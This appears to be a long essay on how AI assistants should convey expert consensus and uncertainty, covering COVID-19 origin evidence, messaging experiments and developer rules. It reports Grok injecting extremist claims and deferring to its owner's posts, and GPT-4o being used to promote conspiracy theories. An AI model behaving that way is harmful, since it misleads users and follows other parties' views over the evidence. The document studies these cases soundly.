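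Generalists reached a similar estimate. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that more than 50 superforecasters, after discussing the question online, gave natural spillover a 74 percent probability. Nobody can score this forecast until the origin is known, so its credibility rests on the forecasters' records on other questions. They also read much of the same published research as the experts, so their agreement with the experts' 77 percent is weaker support than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

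### The WHO group and the intelligence agencies

After more than three years of work, the WHO group reported in June 2025 that an animal origin was the hypothesis best supported by the available scientific data. It could neither rule out nor confirm a laboratory accident, because it hadn't received the information it needed. Of the group's 27 members, 23 signed the report. Three members, from Chinese, Russian and Cambodian institutions, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth did the same and resigned two weeks before publication. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the group's original members later repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

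WHO (2025) announced the report with a comment from its director-general that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". The comment is compatible with the group's conclusion, since a less likely hypothesis can still be possible. But an assistant that quoted only the comment would imply that the WHO's experts had no view about which hypothesis was more likely.

In 2023 the US intelligence agencies were split. The National Intelligence Council, which advises the director of national intelligence, and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and one other agency were undecided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence, after re-examining existing intelligence, according to CBS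 News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. If no other agency has changed its position, five of the nine bodies favour an animal origin, three favour a laboratory origin and one is undecided.

That count is even less useful as a probability than the share of scientists. The agencies that favoured an animal origin stated low confidence when they first gave that view in 2021. ProPublica reports low confidence for the Department of Energy and moderate confidence for the FBI. These two agencies reached their conclusion for different reasons, which they have not made public. Their agreement would be strong support if each had independent evidence that the other accepted, but much weaker support if each thought the other's reasons were poor.

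The agencies agree much more on some narrower questions. In 2023 all of them judged that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all judged that nobody had genetically engineered it. An assistant that says only that the agencies are split on the "lab leak theory" hides this agreement, and some users will take the phrase to mean a weapon. The phrase is also ambiguous. ODNI counts an infection during research-related sampling as a laboratory-associated incident, so the category would include a scientist catching the virus from a bat in a cave, even though the virus was natural and had never been in a laboratory. People who disagree about whether that is a lab leak may only be using different definitions.

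Foreign agencies have made stronger claims. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent. The WHO group asked Germany for more information, as it had asked China and the United States, but had not received everything it needed when it finished its report.

### The records released in June 2026

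In June 2026 ODNI released almost 400 pages of records on the pandemic's origin, including a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the analysts concluded that the Wuhan institute had everything needed for an accidental release of a laboratory-modified coronavirus, but not that a release had happened. This shows that an accident was possible, which most experts already accepted. One of the conditions was access to a close relative of the virus that causes COVID-19, but ODNI's 2023 report describes the institute's known viruses as too distant to be that virus's direct ancestor.

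The Livermore analysts gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: an accident with a modified virus, an accident with a natural virus, and natural emergence. If that means equal probability, a laboratory origin has a probability of two thirds, because two of the three scenarios involve a laboratory. But The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that ODNI described the assessment as giving equal weight to laboratory and natural origins, which suggests a probability of one half. The analysts may have meant neither figure. An assistant that turns phrases like "equal weight" into percentages should first check how many possibilities the phrase covers.

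ODNI's statement accompanying the records, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats a laboratory origin as established and accuses Anthony Fauci, a former head of the US institute for infectious disease research, of helping to suppress the truth. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has sued the government for records, judged that the statement appears to go further than the documents do. The records include emails in which analysts weigh competing explanations, and one analyst urges colleagues to set a very high threshold for blaming laboratory manipulation. A month earlier, a CIA officer had testified that managers altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a laboratory origin, but he acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The CIA dismissed his testimony as political theatre.

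The US government's public position is now much firmer than its agencies' assessments. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the virus's origin. In an April 2025 paper, China's government maintained that the virus arrived on frozen products from abroad. An assistant that followed official sources would therefore give users in Washington and Beijing different answers, and neither would match the WHO group's assessment.

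### Public opinion

Most Americans think the virus came from a laboratory. In March 2023, YouGov and Quinnipiac University each found that about two thirds of US adults thought so. In March 2020, 43 percent of Americans had told the Pew Research Center that the virus arose naturally, and 29 percent that it came from a laboratory. The polls worded their questions differently, but that does not easily explain such a large change.

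New evidence doesn't explain public support for a laboratory origin well. Studies of the early market cases, published in 2022, supported an animal origin. The case for a laboratory origin had also grown, as reporters learned more about coronavirus research in Wuhan and about a rejected 2018 proposal to insert new features into bat coronaviruses. But nobody had shown that a laboratory there had the virus before the outbreak. News coverage had become more favourable to the laboratory hypothesis, and in the weeks before the 2023 polls, news outlets reported that the Department of Energy had changed its view. Many people may therefore have based their views on coverage of one agency's low-confidence judgement.

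The public may have been right to distrust how confidently some scientists in 2020 dismissed the possibility of a laboratory accident. But as with the sheep farmers in Cumbria, good reason to doubt the official account doesn't justify believing a particular alternative.

### Who the relevant experts are, and what they have seen

No single profession has all the expertise the question requires. Virologists can judge whether a genome looks natural, but not whether a technician had an accident. Epidemiologists can trace an outbreak from its early cases if the list of cases is complete. Biosafety specialists know how often laboratories have accidents. Intelligence analysts can read intercepted messages but may have to rely on others to interpret a genome. Ackerman and colleagues' sample was mostly virologists and epidemiologists, so it represents scientific opinion about viruses and outbreaks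 better than opinion about laboratory accidents.

Virologists also have an interest in the answer. If the pandemic had begun with a research accident, many people would want tighter rules for virologists' work, and the survey's respondents suggested more oversight and regulation in that case. Virologists gave a natural origin an average probability of 82 percent, compared with 72 percent among epidemiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. The epidemiologists have less to lose and still favoured a natural origin, so self-interest can't explain much of the result.

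Every group is missing important information. The WHO group had no original raw data from any source. It asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China had provided none of this by June 2025. The intelligence agencies have seen classified reports that the scientists have not, but they are also split. ODNI attributes this largely to differences in how the agencies weigh intelligence, scientific publications and the gaps in both.

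China's secrecy is strong evidence of a laboratory accident only if the government would have been much less secretive about a virus that came from an animal. An outbreak that began with the wildlife trade would also have embarrassed officials, and the missing information includes market records as well as laboratory records. If China would have withheld information with probability 0.9 after an accident and 0.8 after an animal spillover, its secrecy multiplies the odds of an accident by only about 1.1. Someone who thinks officials would have shared everything about the market should give the secrecy far more weight.

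### Three answers to the same question

Suppose a user asks an assistant where COVID-19 came from. If the assistant matched US public opinion, it might reply:

> COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China.

This accurately reflects what most Americans told pollsters in 2023, and it could be true. But it gives the user no reason to believe it and omits that most surveyed scientists lean the other way. The user also can't tell whether "came from a laboratory" means a weapon, an engineered virus or an infected researcher, and these have very different levels of support. Because the answer follows the polls, it would have been the opposite in 2020, and a popular documentary could change it while a finding that few people heard about would not.

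An assistant that matched the experts might reply:

> COVID-19 most likely passed to people from an animal. In a 2024 survey, experts on average put the probability of a natural origin at 77 percent.

This answer is better because it comes from people who understand viruses and outbreaks, and because the number shows the user that these experts could be wrong. But it leaves out that their estimates ranged from near zero to near 100 percent, and that about half of them saw major gaps in the evidence. A precise figure such as 77 percent can also look like a measurement, when it is an average of judgements. The answer would go out of date if new evidence appeared and nobody repeated the survey.

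An assistant that reported the disagreement and its evidence might reply:

> Nobody knows for certain. An animal origin looks more likely, and most virologists and epidemiologists surveyed in 2024 favoured it. Many early cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market. A laboratory accident is also possible. Wuhan's laboratories studied related viruses, sometimes with poor safety precautions, but there is no public evidence that any of them had this virus before the outbreak. US intelligence agencies are split, mostly with low confidence, and China has not released records that could help settle the question.

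This answer gives the more likely explanation, the reasons for it, and each side's main weakness. A user in a hurry can read just the opening sentences. The answer omits some evidence, such as the arguments about the virus's genome, and the writer has to choose what to include. A writer who listed four arguments for a laboratory origin and one for an animal origin could mislead the user even if every sentence were true. The answer also doesn't include a percentage. If a user needs one, the AI could reasonably give "roughly 75 percent for an animal, based on estimates from early 2024", with a warning that new evidence could change the estimate substantially.

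This answer would change as soon as important evidence appeared, without waiting for a poll or a survey. If researchers found a virus more than 99 percent identical in stored samples from a wildlife farm that supplied Wuhan in 2019, an animal origin would become very likely. Finding the same virus in a Wuhan laboratory's records from before the outbreak would make an accident very likely. Blood samples from the Wuhan institute's staff could also help. Its officials said that all staff had tested negative for antibodies to the virus, but outside scientists have not been able to check the stored samples that US agencies believe the institute keeps. A confirmed positive sample from October 2019 would be strong evidence for a laboratory accident. Confirmed negative samples from all the staff would make an accident at that institute less likely, but would be little evidence about other laboratories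 in the city.

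## What experiments show about how readers take consensus, balance and uncertainty

An accurate answer can still mislead readers. Someone who reads about the evidence for both an animal and a laboratory origin of COVID-19 may conclude that experts are evenly split, even if the answer began by stating that they are not. Psychologists have tested how people interpret such statements, mostly with short texts about climate change, vaccines or official statistics, and more recently with AI conversations.

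### Telling readers how far experts agree

Many people underestimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. According to the *gateway belief model*, people who learn how many agree become more likely to believe that humans cause the warming and to worry about it, and these changes increase their support for action.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, tested this on 6,301 US adults. Everyone first answered questions about global warming, which the researchers hid among questions about drunk driving and the Apple watch. Half then read that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening, while the other half sorted words. Everyone then answered the same questions again. Those who had read the sentence raised their estimate of scientists' agreement by 17 points, compared with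 less than 1 point in the other group. Their own beliefs moved much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their belief that humans cause the warming rose by 0.27, compared with 0.07 in the other group.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 10,527 people. The control group read that 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing twice a day.

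Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. The US effects look about twice as large partly because van der Linden and colleagues divided by the variation in how much people's answers changed, which is smaller than the variation in the answers themselves. The middle column below shows the same US results divided by the variation in answers, which makes the two trials easier to compare.

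| Outcome | US trial, as published | US trial, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is warming or changing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After this adjustment, the sentence changed personal beliefs by nearly the same small amount in both trials. The gap in the first row probably arose because participants in one trial had more to learn than those in the other. Participants in the 27 countries already estimated scientists' agreement at 85 percent on average. They were also unusually well educated, with 68 percent holding a university degree, because the researchers recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists.

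Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. A factual answer isn't at fault if it doesn't change that support, because support for a policy also depends on values. A third group also read that 88 percent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but this had no further effect on belief, worry or support.

The model's first test, published in 2015, was much less convincing. Kahan (2017) found in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* that the test's published averages for beliefs and support combined people who read the message with people who read unrelated news. When he separated the groups, their support for action differed by only 2.5 points out of 100 and their belief in climate change by 1.3, differences that could easily be due to chance. The model's creators replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*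 that the message had directly influenced key beliefs.

Kahan seems to be right about the 2015 trial, but it was too small to show that the message doesn't work. If its eleven groups were equal in size, the only control group had about 100 of the 1,104 participants. A comparison with so few people would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, and the later effects on personal beliefs were less than half that size.

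Kahan also argues that people who are told a number and then asked for it may just repeat it, a criticism that applies to the later trials too. In the 2015 data, nearly a third of those who had read the message answered exactly 97. He also describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in which a consensus message raised people's estimates of the probability that humans cause climate change. The effect had disappeared six months later.

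Results on other subjects are mixed. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, messages about vaccination raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 points, but the study found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* tested messages about cannabis as a treatment for chronic pain. Participants in all three groups, including those who read about the scientific consensus, became less convinced that it works. Answering the questions beforehand seems to have affected their later answers, a possible problem for any trial that asks the same questions twice.

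### Why people believe a consensus, and what weakens it

A consensus message can also change what people think of the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, an experiment with 2,545 people, up to about 40 percent of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change came through a higher opinion of climate scientists, especially of their skill. It is reasonable to think more highly of scientists because they agree if they reached their views independently. But nearly all homeopaths also agree with one another, and a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell whether the agreement came from independent judgment.

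One remedy is to explain the value of a consensus before reporting it. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,500 US adults who held false beliefs. Adding the explanation corrected more false beliefs about genetically engineered food than reporting the consensus alone, but it may not have helped on climate change. An assistant could add a sentence about how many separate lines of evidence support a claim, which would also give the user something to check.

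Users also hear contrary claims elsewhere. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, the consensus message lost most of its effect when participants also saw a real petition that denied the consensus exists. Warning them about the misinformation preserved up to two thirds of the effect. ScienceUpFirst describes a much larger study that compared climate messages among more than 13,000 Americans. Messages that combined the consensus with a warning about false debates were among the most successful. They changed beliefs but did not increase donations to environmental causes.

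This is another reason for an assistant to mention the CDC's revised page to parents who ask about vaccines and autism, and to explain what is wrong with it.

### One comment from each side

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that this practice can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether printing the number of experts who hold each view next to the quotations is enough to fix the problem.

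In Koehler's first experiment, participants saw how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews of each of ten unnamed films, and estimated each film's overall score on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. These readers distinguished less sharply between films that most critics liked and films that had divided them. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment, and 0.59 in a third, which made participants pay more attention to the excerpts by having them rate each one.

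His second study used real answers from the University of Chicago's panel of economists. For example, 93 percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. Two economists chosen at random from the panel would be on opposite sides less than 4 percent of the time. All 393 participants saw the percentages for one statement, and some also read one comment from each side.

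When nearly all economists agreed, the paired comments made them seem more divided. Readers were also less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Placing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement readers perceived. On the minimum wage, where 38 percent of economists agreed with the statement and 36 percent disagreed, the comments had little effect.

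These were small studies of paid online participants, and some of the film results were barely significant. They measured what participants thought the experts believed, not participants' own beliefs. But the design was a hard test of false balance, because it gave participants the exact division of expert opinion, which few news articles do. The results suggest that quoting both sides does the most harm on nearly settled questions and little harm on divided ones. Describing both hypotheses about the origin of COVID-19 is therefore less risky for an assistant than giving equal space to someone who denies that HIV causes AIDS.

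Stating the weight of evidence still helps. Northwestern University reports that readers gave less weight to climate-change deniers after reading a statement emphasising the broader agreement among experts. Specific figures seem to work better than vague descriptions. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found in an experiment that people gave higher estimates of scientific agreement when statements included numbers. Koehler cites research in which describing a dissenter as "one of the few who disagrees" only partly corrected the false impression. Koehler also cites a study of vaccines and autism in which figures did more to correct beliefs when accompanied by a photograph of scientists.

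Koehler suggests testing a display that quotes experts in proportion to their numbers. For the carbon tax, that would mean about 46 supporting comments for every opposing one, too many for a short answer. A practical alternative is to explain the majority's evidence at length and describe the dissent in a sentence, noting how few specialists share it.

### Ranges, hedges and trust

Experiments suggest that readers mind vague expressions of doubt more than numerical ranges. This is relevant to developers, who may worry that users will stop trusting an assistant that admits uncertainty. Post-training already tends to penalise expressions of doubt.

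van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperatures. In the unemployment text, some participants read only that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

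Across the three topics, people who saw only the estimate rated their trust in the number at 4.52 on a seven-point scale. Those who saw a range rated it 4.31, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who read the vague sentence rated it 3.51. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, though a second experiment did not reproduce that result.

The vague sentence also contained less information than the range, so this comparison doesn't show that words are worse than numbers. The range showed that the unemployment estimate was probably within 5 percent of the truth, while readers of the sentence had to guess how close it was.

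In the second experiment, some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Ranges may therefore preserve trust partly because readers don't know how to interpret them. But the width can matter a great deal. In early 2019, UK unemployment was estimated to have fallen by 119,000 over the year, with a margin of 96,000 either way, so the true fall could have been as small as 23,000. An assistant should explain what a range means for the user's question instead of just giving it in brackets.

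Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested similar wording on 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Participants read that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent may have slightly lowered trust in the figure, but did not affect trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement of uncertainty could reduce both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges also had only a minimal effect on trust when the statistics were predictions of future deaths.

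In five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on attitudes to COVID-19 science, Kreps and Kriner (2020) found that emphasising the uncertainty in projections reduced trust in some situations. Playing it down could increase support in the short term, but learning that scientists had later reversed a projection could cancel this gain or lower trust. An assistant talks to the same users repeatedly, so it has more trust to lose than the author of a single news article if it has to withdraw a confident answer.

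Readers also differ in what they infer about a source's motives. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Words such as "likely" cause a different problem, because people disagree about what they mean. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports that used the likelihood scale. Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, so "very likely" sounded less probable than it should have and "very unlikely" more probable. Putting the numerical range next to the term reduced the error. If the evidence that a pesticide kills bees justifies "very likely",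 an assistant should write "very likely (more than 90 percent)". Without the number, even a well-calibrated model can leave readers less confident than the evidence justifies.

### Conversations with an AI

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested much longer messages in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. One group then had three exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo aimed at changing their minds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, as from 80 percent sure to 64 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true, one misleading and none false.

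The model could respond to the specific evidence each person gave, which a single sentence about consensus can't do. Several later studies tested what made the conversations persuasive. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that its effect disappeared when it had to persuade people without facts or evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and their beliefs weakened about as much as those of participants who knew they were talking to an AI. The content of the arguments therefore seems to matter more than who appears to be making them.

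That should make an assistant more willing to explain the evidence behind an expert view. But people who find an argument convincing may not have checked its facts. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the claims less accurate. Many of the issues involved values as well as facts, so the effects may differ in size for purely empirical questions.

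The same kind of conversation can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theory when told to argue for it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version had very similar effects. Participants rated the model more favourably when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it.

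More encouragingly, this study also found that a later conversation correcting the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and that instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. An accuracy requirement therefore limits what a model can argue persuasively, but only if the developer or operator imposes it. These trials used much weaker models than those of late 2026, so their effect sizes may be out of date.

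### What a change of belief can show

Counting movement towards the experts' view as success in a trial assumes that the experts are right. In 1980, a message saying that nearly all stomach specialists blamed acid for ulcers would probably have changed patients' beliefs, and so counted as a success, even though the specialists were wrong about the main cause. Belief change shows that a message is persuasive, but whether that is good for readers depends on how often such messages are true.

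Suppose a style of explanation moves readers 20 points towards whatever answer the assistant gives. If the assistant is right on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions, readers move 18 points towards the truth on average. If it is right on 60 percent, they move only 4 points, and if it is right less than half the time, they move away from the truth. A more persuasive assistant therefore needs a more accurate standard for choosing its answers, because its mistakes mislead readers more.

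Trials can still show whether readers understood an answer as the developer intended. If an assistant reports that 97 percent of specialists agree and readers conclude that 75 percent do, the wording has failed, whichever target the developer chose.

None of the trials described here compared answers based on different targets. Researchers could do this by giving people a long list of empirical questions, including some on which experts had once been wrong. One group would read answers based on opinion polls, another would read answers based on what experts believed before the matter was settled, and a third would read an AI's assessment of the evidence available at that time. The researchers would then calculate a Brier score for each reader's final probability. They would have to make sure the AI hadn't learned the later results in training. Asking about future events, such as the results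 of unfinished field trials, would avoid this problem, but the researchers would have to wait for the answers.

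## What developers, governments and Wikipedia prescribe

Developers and governments have written rules for AI answers without waiting for trials of this kind. Their rules are easiest to compare on a question where public belief, an official body and the evidence all differ, such as whether vaccines cause autism. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 13 percent of US adults said that vaccines cause autism, 36 percent said they don't, and 51 percent were unsure. Large studies have found no link, but the CDC revised its page on the subject in November 2025 to say that those studies have not ruled one out.

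### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued about this problem for more than twenty years, and their neutrality policy is older and more detailed than any AI company's. It requires an article to represent every significant view published in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources, a principle editors call *due weight*. How common a view is among the general public or among editors doesn't count. A view with almost no support in reliable sources may get no space. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't discuss people who think it is flat, though a separate article does.

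Suppose 18 of 20 scientific reviews conclude that a pesticide kills honeybees and two conclude that it doesn't. Under the policy, an article would state the majority's conclusion, explain its basis, and describe the other two reviews in a few sentences. A poll in which 60 percent of the public called the pesticide harmless would belong, if anywhere, in a passage about public opinion.

Under Wikipedia's guideline on medical sources, editors should prefer reviews of many studies and position statements from major medical bodies to single studies and news reports. This makes them less likely to count several reports of one finding as separate evidence.

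Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, an editor who is certain that something is true must still wait until a reliable source has published it. If Wikipedia had existed in 1984, its editors could have reported that two Australian doctors suspected a bacterium of causing ulcers. They could not have concluded that the doctors were right, and would probably have had to wait for the clinical trials of the early 1990s to say so. But the rule also keeps out false claims from thousands of confident people, and it lets readers check a published source when they can't check an anonymous editor's judgement. Users have the same difficulty in checking an AI's judgement, which is the best argument for giving an assistant a similar rule.

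The rule works only if editors choose the right sources. They keep a public list that rates often-disputed sources on a scale from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". They deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in 2017. They rate *The New York Times* as reliable, but Fox News as unreliable on politics and science. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its main critics, argues that the list shuts out much of the conservative press. In 2025 he called for editors to abolish source blacklists.

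There is some evidence that Wikipedia leans left. In a 2024 study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado found that articles tended to mention right-leaning US public figures in somewhat more negative language than left-leaning ones. The study doesn't show that the source list caused the difference, or that the negative statements were false. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared thousands of Wikipedia articles on US politics with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and found that Wikipedia's wording leaned further towards the Democrats, but that the gap shrank as articles were revised more.

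These criticisms matter much more for politics than for medicine. Admitting Fox News as a source would hardly change an article on vaccines and autism, because editors rely on medical reviews there. A more serious risk for science is that editors might judge a source by whether it agrees with sources they already trust. A mistaken consensus could then persist, because any source that contradicted it would look unreliable. A developer who gave an assistant a list of trusted sources would face the same risk, and could reduce it by rating sources on their past accuracy.

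### When an official body contradicts the evidence

Wikipedia's medical guideline counts national health agencies among the best sources, so it gives editors less help when an agency departs from the research. Editors can still handle the CDC's position on vaccines and autism, because the World Health Organization, the American Academy of Pediatrics and many reviews disagree with it. They would have had more trouble in March 2020, when the most prominent health bodies all played down airborne spread of COVID-19 and the best objections came from aerosol specialists outside those bodies.

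In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues say they want Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. They also tell Claude to avoid "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people. Replying that "opinions differ" on vaccines and autism to avoid offending anyone would break this rule. Askell and colleagues still describe the constitution on Anthropic's website as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

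The constitution doesn't specify how much evidence Claude needs before it contradicts an agency. Calibration partly answers this, because an agency's statement is evidence whose strength depends on how the agency reached it. Suppose the old CDC would have denied a link between vaccines and autism with probability 0.95 if there was none and 0.1 if there was one. Its denial then multiplied the odds against a link by 9.5. Suppose also that the health secretary's appointees would have published the new page with probability 0.9 whether or not there was a link. The new page then multiplies the odds by 1, so a calibrated model shouldn't change its estimate.

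Askell and colleagues also urge restraint because Claude talks to so many people. Nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make everyone's views more alike. They therefore ask Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves, while leaving it free to say that a claim is false.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has told its model Grok to be more suspicious of authority. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. One described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A later version told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from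 the media are biased.

A model can refuse to defer blindly to authorities and still be well calibrated, but not if it starts from distrust. Suppose a medical body is right on 95 percent of the questions it rules on. A model that knows only the body's verdict should be 95 percent sure of it, which gives an expected Brier score of about 0.05. If the model's instructions lowered its confidence to 70 percent, the expected score would be 0.11, more than twice as bad. General scepticism makes answers more accurate only if the model would otherwise trust authorities more than their record justifies.

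Grok's instructions also show how a few words can change whose beliefs a model follows. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI deleted the line. In its apology, xAI mainly blamed other instructions, active for about 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Grok had copied extremist views from users' posts, so it was in effect following the beliefs of a small and unusual part of the public.

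In the same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contentious question. xAI then instructed it to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI had published the prompts, which is a strong argument for publishing them, although prompts don't show what a model learned in training.

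### What the rules mean by balance and neutrality

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but they don't specify whose consensus they mean. Researchers agree that the evidence shows no link between vaccines and autism, for example, while half of the US public is unsure. If the consensus had to include the public, Claude would have to present the link as one of several reasonable views. Consensus among researchers is the more natural reading, because in the same passage Askell and colleagues ask Claude to keep its facts accurate and complete on politically sensitive topics.

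The passage also says that people across the political spectrum should *rightly* see Claude as fair and trustworthy. The word "rightly" is important because people's distrust doesn't show that Claude has been unfair if they distrust it only for reporting what the vaccine studies found.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It deleted most of the detailed rules on style, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model, which the document now calls GPT, should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. A parent who sounds suspicious of vaccines should therefore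 get the same facts as one who doesn't. This rules out following public belief at the individual level, by telling each user what that user already thinks.

OpenAI's position on correcting users has become firmer. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, included an example in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat. After stating the facts once, the model was to reply that everyone is entitled to their beliefs and that it was not there to persuade anyone. OpenAI predicted that this principle would be contentious. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asked the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources, which is close to Wikipedia's rule.

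The latest revision changed the Model Spec's structure more than its approach to facts. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the October version replaced the August 2026 version's chapter "Seek the truth together" with one called "Be honest and transparent". The new chapter mainly requires GPT to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

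That complaint applies to objectivity as well. People agree on what an objective answer about the shape of the Earth looks like, but they might disagree about vaccines. Objectivity there could mean reporting the positions of the CDC and the researchers without choosing between them, or explaining that the researchers have the evidence and the CDC does not. The second reading is better because, under the first, any agency could make a question count as disputed by changing what its website says.

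Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under *ideological neutrality*, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

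Neither of the order's principles mentions public opinion, and most developers would accept the truth-seeking principle as written. But the order's examples of bias, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, all concern one side of US politics, so an official who read only those could easily overlook bias in the other direction. The order also doesn't define "reliable information", so an official could argue that the CDC's page makes the reliable information on vaccines contradictory.

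*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes *maximum equal approval* as the standard for neutrality. On a controversial topic, an answer should convince as many people as possible on each side that it fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from both sides. Stray considers accuracy insufficient because a machine can deceive people using only true facts.

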